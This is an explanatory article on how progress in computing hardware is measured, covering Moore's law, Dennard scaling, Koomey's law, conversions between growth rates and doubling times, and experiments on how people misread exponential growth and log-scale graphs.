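# Measuring the pace of progress in computing hardware, and whether it is speeding up or slowing down

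## What is measured when people say hardware is improving

Computing hardware improves when people can get more calculation from a chip, a given amount of money or a given amount of electricity. Engineers have tracked this progress since the early 1960s, when the first integrated circuits put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. "Hardware is improving" can refer to at least six quantities, which have grown at very different rates.

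| Quantity | Usual unit | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a count | finer fabrication, larger chips |
| Speed of a chip | FLOP/s | more arithmetic circuits, a faster clock, fewer bits per number |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar | a faster chip at the same price, or the same chip for less |
| Energy efficiency | FLOP per joule | smaller transistors, lower voltage, fewer bits per number |
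| Total installed capacity | H100-equivalents | more chips in use, and better ones |
| Training compute | FLOP | more chips, better ones, longer runs |

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and the circuits that do a chip's arithmetic are made of many transistors wired together. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) surveys processors from the Intel 4004 of 1971, with 2,300 transistors, to a chip with 54 billion. Transistors are easy to count, but users want a chip for the operations it can perform. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that need not be whole, and FLOP/s is how many of these a chip can do each second.

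That speed depends on the chip's number format, or precision, which is how many bits it uses for each number. A 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit format about three. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less silicon, so more of them fit on a chip, and the chip has a separate rated speed for each format. Neural networks still work well with fewer digits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reviews evidence that hardware support for shorter formats and similar specialisation have raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI hardware and models, found that new formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Comparing an old chip at 32 bits with a new one at 8 combines the gain from a better chip with the gain from coarser arithmetic. The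 second gain is limited, because a number cannot have fewer than one bit.

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price. Operations per dollar is the speed multiplied by the number of seconds the chip will work before its owner retires it, divided by the price plus the electricity bill. Energy efficiency can be given as FLOP per joule or FLOP/s per watt, which are the same number because a watt is one joule per second.

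Installed capacity describes the world's stock of chips, while the measures above each describe a single chip. It is usually counted in units of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip used as the standard for comparison. In January 2026 the total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, or roughly 700 watts per unit. The stock can grow quickly even in a year when no chip improves, because factories keep making existing ones.

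Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, not the number performed per second. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Training compute as a product

The compute in a training run is the result of four numbers multiplied together:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

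The third number is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each rated at 10^14 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The total is roughly 10^23 FLOP. Two years later, it buys 3,000 chips that are twice as fast and runs them at 40% of their rated speed for 60 days. The new total is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 times the old one. Chip speed rose by 41% a year, while training compute grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The additional growth came from buying more chips and running them longer.

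Real training runs have grown in much the same way. Google trained one of its networks on 800 graphics processors in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports this twentyfold increase. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that chip speed has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and running time by 1.53, while training compute has grown by about 4.2. (The first three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because the records for many models are missing at least one of the numbers.) The share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves has grown much less, at perhaps 1.1× a year in the 22 models that have an estimate. By these figures, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a log scale. A report that training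 compute has quadrupled in a year is therefore very weak evidence of how fast chips are improving.

### Moore's law

The best-known claim about hardware concerns the first row of the table. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components on a circuit had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He was counting the components on the circuit with the lowest cost per component. Adding components to a circuit at first makes each one cheaper, since they share one piece of silicon and one package, but past some point defects spoil so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component at a tenth of the 1965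 cost, and 65,000 in 1975.

Moore extrapolated from only five points, for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He expected the rate to continue in the short term, "if not to increase", and saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

The yearly doubling held for about that long. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth in components per chip into factors. Sixteen years of yearly doubling had raised the number about 65,000-fold since the first planar (flat) transistor in 1959. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together, these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

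Moore expected the first two factors, area and finer lines, to continue and the third, cleverness, to run out. The newest memory designs already packed their parts almost as tightly as geometry allows, and he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. Spread over sixteen years, the factors come to 1.21× a year for area, 1.24× for finer lines and 1.33× for cleverness, which multiply to 2. Without cleverness, the product is 1.5× a year, a doubling in about 1.7 years. Moore himself forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s, and this two-year doubling is what people now usually mean by Moore's law.

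The revision forecast a slowdown in growth, from 100% a year to 41%. It also changed the quantity being tracked, from the circuits with the lowest cost per component in the 1965 chart to the most complex circuits on the market in the 1975 charts. The two-year figure has still been fairly accurate over the long run. Going from 2,300 transistors to 54 billion takes about 24.5 doublings, or about one every two years over the fifty years Jani covers. This average doesn't show whether the pace changed in between.

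Moore did not predict a doubling of speed in either of his papers. For about three decades that hardly mattered, because of a second regularity in which speed rose along with transistor counts.

### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 an IBM team led by Robert Dennard worked out what happens to a transistor when engineers shrink everything about it in proportion. The recipe of Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, starts from a scaling factor κ (kappa). Divide every length by κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, the electrode that turns the switch on and off. Divide the voltages by κ as well, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The rest follows:

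- The current through the transistor falls by κ, and so does its capacitance, the amount of charge needed per volt to switch it.
- The time to switch also falls by κ, so the circuit can run κ times faster.
- Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses κ² less of it.
- Each circuit also takes up κ² less area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same.

With κ = 1.4, one generation of shrinking fits twice as many transistors on the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gets no hotter. The team tested the idea by building two sets of transistors that differed in scale by a factor of five (κ = 5), with gate insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. When they shrank the voltage and current scales by five, the two sets of measured curves nearly coincided.

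One property, how sharply a transistor turns off, did not follow the rule. Below its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on, a transistor still leaks a little current. This current falls exponentially as the voltage drops, but how steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues flagged this as a concern for memory chips.

Thirty years later, leakage had become a concern for every chip. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that lowering the threshold voltage makes leakage grow exponentially, so designers had to stop lowering it. With the threshold voltage fixed, cutting the supply voltage further makes circuits slower. From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onward, supply voltages fell slowly, if at all. The gate insulator was another obstacle because it leaks badly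 when it is less than about seven atoms thick. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) lists this limit alongside the difficulty of going below one volt.

The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so under full Dennard scaling with κ = 1.4 it falls by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4², or about 2.8. In the per-generation figures of Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, twice as many transistors could then run at a clock speed 1.4 times as high on the same power. The extra transistors also let the processor complete 1.4 times as many instructions per clock cycle, so performance doubled. Later, the energy per switch only halved in each generation. Doubling the number of transistors used up all of that saving, so the clock speed could not rise.

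"Around 2005" is a reasonable summary of when Dennard scaling ended, but it is hard to give one exact date. Chipmakers had never followed the scaling rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, and that power density rose about thirtyfold as designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. Voltage stopped falling before clock speeds stopped rising, which The Shape of Code dates to 2007. By 2006 Dennard himself was studying what shrinking transistors could still deliver at a constant supply voltage (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*).

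Transistor count was a decent guide to speed until the extra transistors began going largely into additional processing units that work side by side. These units help only with work that can be split into parallel pieces. Ordinary programs, such as word processors, often split badly, while the arithmetic of neural networks splits very well, so AI has gained more from the extra transistors.

### Two meanings of "accelerating"

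A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor every year. Growth is superexponential when that factor rises over time and subexponential when it falls. On a log scale, exponential growth is a straight line, superexponential growth bends upward and subexponential growth bends downward.

The three quantities below each start at 100 and grow by 50% in the first year. The amount added each year is in parentheses.

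| Year | Exponential (50%, 50%, 50%) | Superexponential (50%, 60%, 70%) | Subexponential (50%, 40%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 (+50) | 150 (+50) | 150 (+50) |
| 2 | 225 (+75) | 240 (+90) | 210 (+60) |
| 3 | 338 (+113) | 408 (+168) | 273 (+63) |

The amount added goes up every year in all three columns, including the last, where the percentage growth rate is falling. All three quantities are therefore accelerating in the physics sense, which is that their speed is rising. Any steady exponential accelerates in this sense, even a savings account with a fixed 1% interest rate, so this definition isn't useful for hardware. "Accelerating" therefore has to mean that the percentage growth rate is rising, and "slowing down" that it is falling.

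Recent chip sales show that yearly increases can get larger while the growth rate falls. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity new AI chips add to the world each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the quarterly addition at the start of 2023 is set to 1, it would be 6 a year later, 15 the year after that and 37.5 at the start of 2026. The yearly increases are 5, 9 and 22.5, even though the growth rate fell sharply after the first year.

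### Why forecasters need the rates

Many questions about the future of AI depend on when a given buyer will be able to afford a given amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues treat price-performance as the function that converts a budget in dollars into a budget in operations, so its growth rate determines that date. For example, for hardware progress alone to cut the compute cost of a training run from $1 billion today to $10 million, price-performance would have to rise a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings. That would take a little over 13 years if each doubling takes two years, about the figure that Pilz and colleagues cite for graphics processors in machine learning, and nearly 20 years if each takes three.

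A date projected from hardware price-performance alone is usually too late for a given level of AI performance, because better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop of more than 200-fold. If price-performance doubled every two years, hardware would account for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of more than 50 would have to come from algorithms and other savings.

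The calculation is different for the biggest developers because their budgets also grow. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. Compute in the largest training runs grows 4.2× a year, a rate that would increase it a hundredfold in a little over three years if developers can keep raising their spending.

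## Converting between yearly rates, doubling times and multiples per decade

People state the same growth rate in several units, and each converts exactly into the others. Let g be the yearly growth factor, so that a rise of 49% a year means g = 1.49. After t years of steady growth, a quantity is g^t times its starting size. The other units follow from that:

- **Doubling time.** Set g^t = 2 and take logarithms of both sides. The answer is t = ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.
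- **OOMs per year** are log10 g.
- **The decade multiple** is g^10.
- **Years per factor of ten**, the unit that the research group AI Impacts uses for hardware prices, are 1 / log10 g, or about 3.3 doubling times.

For a yearly growth factor of g = 1.49, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.74 years. The same growth is 0.17 orders of magnitude per year, or 54-fold per decade.

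A doubling time of T years corresponds to a yearly growth factor of g = 2^(1/T). Doubling every two years therefore means growing 41% a year, not 50%, because the second year's growth builds on the first year's. Factors are also easy to confuse with percentages. Growth of 2.5× a year is a rise of 150%, not 250%.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Decade multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
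| 10% (1.1×) | 7.3 years | 0.04 | 2.6× |
| 30% (1.3×) | 2.6 years | 0.11 | 14× |
| 41% (1.41×) | 2 years | 0.15 | 32× |
| 49% (1.49×) | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 54× |
| 59% (1.59×) | 1.5 years | 0.20 | about 100× |
| 100% (2×) | 1 year | 0.30 | 1,024× |
| 150% (2.5×) | 9 months | 0.40 | about 9,500× |
| 400% (5×) | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 10 million× |

Unlike the other units, OOMs add when growth factors multiply. Chip speed rose by 0.15 OOMs a year (1.41×) and training compute by 0.62 (4.2×), so faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Doubling times give the same share if the division is reversed. Training compute doubles in 0.48 years and chip speed in 2, and 0.48 / 2 is 0.24. Dividing the yearly percentage increases, 41% by 320%, gives the wrong answer of 13%.

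Three of the rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. AI chips sold since 2023 have given 49% more performance per dollar each year, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, and training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. A menu switches all of these between yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude per year. The June 2024 version of the dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, already had such a menu. This is good practice because readers can immediately check whether a trend looks fast only because of its unit.

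### Koomey's law and its revision

Energy efficiency is a good example of how much the unit matters. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) measures it as the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load, divided by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour.

Koomey took the speeds from Nordhaus, or from benchmarks that he rescaled to match Nordhaus's figures. For power, he accepted only measurements. Some came from surveys of early computers from the 1950s and 1960s. He measured other old machines himself, in Microsoft's archives, in a private collection of home computers and in his in-laws' basement. For portable computers, he subtracted the power used by the screen.

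Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. That is 40 doublings, or about a trillionfold increase. For personal computers alone, the doubling time from 1975 was 1.52 years. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, rose even faster during the switch to transistors and then slowed for a while. Even so, a steady exponential accounted for 98.3% of the variation over the whole period (R² = 0.983).

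The trend had already ended when Koomey and colleagues published it in 2011. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explained that the 2011 work had not examined the years after 2000 in detail. When he reanalyzed the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 almost exactly matched this slower rate. Koomey attributed the change to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dated to "2000 or so". That is earlier than the usual date of 2005, but close to when supply voltages stopped falling.

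The close fit missed this large slowdown because nine years at the slower pace leave computers only about five times less efficient than the old pace would have made them. That is a gap of 0.7 OOMs in a series that covers twelve. Computers from any one recent year also differed from each other by a factor of two or three, which made the gap easy to overlook.

*Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016), an article by Koomey and AMD's Sam Naffziger in the magazine Electronic Design, converts the change to gains per decade to show its size. Doubling every year and a half gives a 100-fold gain per decade, while doubling every two and a half years gives only 16-fold. The equivalent yearly rates are 59% and 32%. Technology improving at the faster rate gains about 20% a year on technology improving at the slower one, which compounds to a sixfold advantage in efficiency after ten years.

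Small changes in the doubling time have a large effect on the multiple per decade. The measured doubling time of 1.57 years gives an 83-fold increase per decade, but rounding it down to 1.5 years, a change of less than four weeks, gives over 100-fold.

Koomey had already used the 100-fold figure as a forecast. In a podcast quoted in insideHPC's *Is There a Moore's Law for Energy Efficiency?* (2012), he said that efficiency would rise by a factor of 100 over ten years "if these trends continue", and that friends at Intel expected them to continue for at least another ten years. Supercomputers provide a rough check. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best result on the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, a 14.5-fold gain. A doubling time of 2.6 years implies a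 14-fold gain, so the 2011 paper already contained the data for a much better forecast. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because these are different machines from Koomey's and the decade starts nearly two years later.

Later studies agree that efficiency is growing more slowly than under the original law, but differ on the rate. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar's *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (2024) puts the doubling time of the best supercomputers' efficiency at 2.29 years. The study used data on 9,682 machines from thirty editions of the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles* (2024). Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* found a doubling time of 2.1 years, using data that start in 2009 because earlier figures are unreliable.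 Small differences in doubling time become large over a decade, with doubling times of 2.1, 2.29 and 2.6 years giving 27-fold, 21-fold and 14-fold increases.

All of these figures describe computers at full load. Most personal computers run at full load only 1–2% of the time, so the power they draw while idle matters more to their owners. Koomey and Naffziger also estimated efficiency in typical use, which for servers they based on the power drawn at 10% load. Between 2009 and 2016, servers' efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years, and their efficiency in typical use doubled every 1.7 years. They expected the faster trend to end as idle power approached zero. In the data centres of companies such as Google and Amazon, where servers run at much higher loads, they found that efficiency was improving at about the slower, full-load rate.

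*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still defines Koomey's law by its original figure, a doubling every 1.57 years, even though that figure has since been revised. The paper adds that the trend is flattening.

### How conversion changes a range of uncertainty

Small differences in a yearly rate compound into large differences in the multiple per decade, so converting from one to the other also widens the error bars. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, based on chip sales from 2023 to 2025.

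| Unit | Slow end | Central estimate | Fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 36% | 49% | 66% |
| Doubling time | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| OOMs per year | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Decade multiple | 22× | 54× | 159× |

A doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years and growth of 22-fold to 159-fold per decade describe the same evidence, but readers will probably think the trend is fairly well known if they see the first range and that nobody knows much about it if they see the second. The second range looks wider because the difference compounds. From the same starting point, performance at the fast end is 1.22 times that at the slow end after one year, and about 7 times after ten.

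The wide range is the right one for a ten-year forecast because the average rate itself is uncertain. If the true average is 36%, the forecast overstates growth every year, and the errors compound. The range would be narrower if the average were exactly 49% and each year's growth varied independently between about 36% and 66%. Good and bad years would then partly cancel, so the spread on a log scale would grow with the square root of the number of years, and the decade range would be only about 39-fold to 74-fold.

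Even the wide range is too narrow for a forecast, because it accounts for error in fitting a steady trend to three years of sales but not for the possibility that growth later speeds up or slows down.

Doubling times are awkward to compare with growth rates because a shorter time means faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the range for price-performance at 32 bits as a doubling time of 1.6 to 2.91 years, but as "0.18; 0.10" in OOMs per year, with the larger number first. Doubling times are also awkward when growth may be close to zero. If a quantity is changing by between −5% and 15% a year, the fast end of the range has a doubling time of five years, but the slow end has none, because a shrinking quantity never doubles. The same range can be written in OOMs as −0.02 to 0.06 per year.

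### Averages and falling prices

Epoch AI estimates that chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of 1.23 × 1.91 = 2.35 over the two years. The average growth rate is 53% a year, because steady growth at that rate would have produced the same total increase.

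Averaging the two percentages gives 57%, which is slightly too high. Averaging the doubling times (3.3 and 1.1 years) is less accurate. It gives 2.2 years, which is growth of only 37% a year, or a two-year gain of 1.87 times instead of 2.35. Averaging the orders of magnitude per year (0.09 and 0.28) gives the right answer, 53%.

Averaging the doubling times of individual years gives the wrong answer because slow years have very long doubling times, which dominate the average. If performance per dollar had not improved at all in 2024, its doubling time that year would have been infinite, and so would the average, however much it improved in 2025. Averaging doubling times works only when each one covers a single doubling. If one doubling took one year and the next took three, the quantity doubled twice in four years, so the average doubling time is correctly two years.

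A percentage fall in price gives a larger percentage rise in performance per dollar, so treating the two as equal is another mistake. If a chip's price falls by 30% and its speed stays the same, a dollar buys 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as much speed, a rise of 43%. In general, a price fall of p (as a fraction) is a rise of p / (1 − p) in performance per dollar, and a rise of r in performance per dollar is a price fall of r / (1 + r). The difference is negligible for small changes, since a 5% fall is a 5.3% rise, but hardware prices rarely change that slowly.

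Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), an annual survey of data about AI, reports that hardware costs fall 30% a year and energy efficiency rises 40% a year. The fall in cost is the larger improvement, because it means a dollar buys about 43% more performance each year. The 30% figure may be a mistake, though. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives 30% as the rise in performance per dollar, which is equivalent to a fall in cost of only 23%. Over a decade, a dollar would buy 14 times as much performance if performance per dollar rose 30% a year, and 35 times as much if cost fell 30% a year.

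SiliconANGLE (2025), reporting on the AI Index, wrote that AI models were "consuming 40% less energy than a year ago". If hardware becomes 40% more efficient, the same work takes 1 / 1.4 = 71% of the energy, so the saving is 29%. The efficiency figure also describes hardware, while the energy AI models consume also depends on their size and how much people use them.

Growth factors avoid these problems. They also make large changes easier to distinguish. Price falls of 90% and 99% look similar, but a dollar buys ten times as much after the first and a hundred times as much after the second.

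### When to use a year and when to use a decade

The data behind a growth figure can cover a much longer or shorter period than the one used to state it. Koomey's doubling time of 1.57 years is based on 63 years of data, while the 54-fold increase per decade in performance per dollar is based on three years.

A growth rate measured over a decade depends less on the choice of start and end dates than one measured over a shorter period. New generations of chips arrive every few years and buyers move to them in waves, several of which fall within ten years of data. Performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation.

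Errors in the data also matter less over a long period. Grace (2017), who tried to work out for AI Impacts how fast computing had recently been getting cheaper, found conflicting prices and speeds everywhere. Grace observed that a trend covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can still be visible when points are wrong by three orders of magnitude, but that half an order of magnitude of progress in the last few years "could be entirely lost in that much noise".

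A decade multiple does not show when the growth happened. If a quantity grows 60% a year for seven years and then 20% a year for three, it ends up 46 times as large. Someone who sees only this multiple will calculate an average of 47% a year and may well plan on that rate, although current growth is less than half of it.

Yearly rates reveal a change in pace much sooner than multiples per decade do. They also suit anyone deciding whether to buy chips now or wait for the next generation. Their weakness is that a single year can fall within a spurt or a lull. For example, the same three years of sales produced rates of both 6% a year and a doubling every year. Over a decade, performance per dollar would rise 1.8-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second, more than 500 times as much.

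Converting a yearly rate into a decade multiple is questionable because it assumes that growth will continue at the same rate for ten years, which is exactly what people dispute when they argue about whether hardware progress is speeding up or slowing down. A decade multiple is fair when it describes ten years that have already happened, as Nvidia's "1,000 times in ten years" does. When the data cover only two or three years, it is safer to give a yearly rate and the dates it covers.

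Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, which shows the risk of extending a yearly rate over a decade. At that year's sixfold rate, the computing power added each quarter would have increased 60-million-fold in a decade, against about 9,500-fold at the rate since. Converting a rate to other units does not show whether it has been steady. Epoch AI's dashboard gives that information in its text, which mentions the earlier sixfold rate beside the current figure and notes beside the 49% for performance per dollar that the gains came in spurts.

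## Experiments on how people read growth rates and log scales

People can make very different estimates from the same information when it is given in different but equivalent units. Psychologists and economists have tested this since the 1970s with figures on pollution, loans, epidemics and fuel. None of the experiments below used hardware trends, but the arithmetic of growth is the same for all of these subjects, so the kinds of mistakes people make probably carry over to hardware better than their exact sizes do.

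### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the typical participant as multiplying by a constant factor that was much too small, rather than adding the same amount each year. Most people used only about 20% of the true exponent when they saw numbers, and 4% when they saw a graph. For the pollution index, using 20% of the exponent means growth of 1.22× a year instead of 2.7×, which leads to an answer of about 400. Using 4% leads to about 180. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation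 of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that a longer series did not improve people's extrapolations.

Economists call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines it as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition. Someone who does this with growth of 49% a year will add 49% ten times and expect a 5.9-fold gain in a decade, but the true gain is 54-fold.

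Stango and Zinman measured the bias with old household surveys. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 and paid in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Repaying $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, because the borrower owes less every month, but it looks like 20%. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the bias changes what people do than an experiment would be.

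### Percentages against doubling times

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) is the closest test of the choice of unit. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grow 26% a day, and that hand-washing and social distancing would reduce this to 9%. Others read that cases double every 3 days, and that the same measures would lengthen the doubling time to 8 days. Apart from rounding, both versions describe the same growth rates. Schonger and Sele also asked half the students for a number of cases and half for a length of time. They told all the students not to use a calculator.

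The table gives the median answers. The percentages in parentheses are the shares of students who underestimated the growth, or the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Students given a daily percentage | Students given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
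| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

For fast growth, the median answer was 67 times too low when the growth rate was given as a percentage and 4 times too low when it was given as a doubling time. The fast epidemic doubles every three days, so it doubles exactly ten times in 30 days, and doubling a number ten times is much easier than adding 26% thirty times. Doubling times also helped with the slow epidemic, which doubles 3.75 times in 30 days, so the advantage doesn't depend on having a whole number of doublings.

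Hardware growth of 49% a year produces 5.75 doublings in a decade, a number between those for the two epidemics. People who guess the result would probably make errors of an intermediate size. Readers who see only "49% a year" may make this mistake, though an analyst with a spreadsheet will not.

Asking for a time helped even more than changing the unit, and the advantage remains when both kinds of answer are compared as times. That comparison is needed because an error of a few days can correspond to a large error in cases. The students who answered 15,000 cases were in effect assuming a doubling time of 7.6 days, at which it would take 76 days to reach a million. The median student given the same percentage but asked for the time said 30 days, which is correct. For hardware, people may therefore do better with "when will $10 million buy what $1 billion buys today?" than with "how much more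 will a dollar buy in ten years?"

The question about slowing the epidemic is the most relevant to hardware, since it involves a change in the growth rate. It also produced the worst answers. With doubling times, the median answer was closer to the truth but still 12 times too low, and the share of students who underestimated the benefit did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, reanalyzed the data from the 227 students who had estimated numbers of cases, so their study does not count as a replication. Each student had estimated the outcomes of both the fast and the slow epidemic, and the benefit of slowing the epidemic is the difference between the two. Among students who were asked about slowing first, the estimated benefit was only about 37% of the difference between their own two estimates if they were given growth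 rates as percentages, and 14% if they were given doubling times. Doubling times had helped students estimate the outcome of each epidemic, but not the benefit of slowing it.

Students who had estimated the two outcomes first were much more consistent, at 69% and 81%. Anyone reporting a slowdown in hardware can apply this by giving both outcomes, as Koomey and Naffziger did for energy efficiency.

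Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Of the students who estimated cases, 83% of those given percentages and 91% of those given doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Direct instruction may help more. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told some Americans that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine that cases rise at a steady pace. This changed how they perceived the growth, but it is impossible to tell whether the doubling time or the warning was responsible.

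Schonger and Sele suggest that people convert percentage growth rates to doubling times themselves with the rule of 72, which approximates the doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage. The rule works well at 9% but badly at the rates common in hardware. For growth of 49% a year, it gives a doubling time of 1.47 years instead of 1.74. Over a decade, that implies a 112-fold gain instead of a 54-fold one.

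### The miles-per-gallon illusion

Differences between doubling times can also mislead, just as differences in miles per gallon do. Over 10,000 miles, switching from a car that does 10 miles per gallon to one that does 15 saves 333 gallons. Switching from 30 to 50 saves only 133, although the increase in miles per gallon is four times as large. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in 2008 that people tend to judge fuel savings by the difference in miles per gallon, and so undervalue replacing the least efficient cars. They recommended stating gallons per mile instead.

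A doubling time is also an inverted ratio, since it gives years per doubling rather than doublings per year. Adding half a year to a doubling time of 1 year cuts growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 102-fold, while adding half a year to a doubling time of 3 years cuts it only from 10-fold to 7-fold. The contrast is obvious in doublings per decade, which fall from 10 to 6.7 in the first case and from 3.3 to 2.9 in the second.

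Whether to use a ratio or its inverse depends on the question. Miles per gallon is the right unit for working out how far a full tank will go, and a doubling time is the right unit for working out how long to wait. A hundredfold improvement takes 6.6 doublings, so adding half a year to the doubling time delays that improvement by 3.3 years, whether the original doubling time was 1 year or 3. It is plausible that people misjudge changes in doubling times in the same way, but this is a guess, because Larrick and Soll studied only fuel.

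Inverting a ratio can also help. Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people extrapolate growth better when it is presented as a decline, for example when a rising petrol price is expressed as the falling number of litres a dollar buys. They showed students at Utrecht series that fell exponentially over five years and asked some of them for the value five years later. The median student's answer implied 54–65% of the true exponent, compared with about 20% for rising series, and the best quarter were roughly right. This is probably because a falling series has already covered most of the distance to its final value and cannot go below zero. The benefit was smaller with graphs.

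For hardware, this suggests that people will extrapolate a falling price per unit of computing more accurately than rising performance per dollar, although very large price falls are still hard to tell apart.

### Log and linear graphs

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis et al., 2020) reports an April 2020 experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw a graph of American COVID-19 deaths, half with a linear axis and half with a log axis. When asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had increased more, 84% of the linear-axis group and 41% of the log-axis group answered correctly. The paper's regression results imply that, on a similar question about an invented disease, 92% were right with the linear axis and 10% with the log axis.

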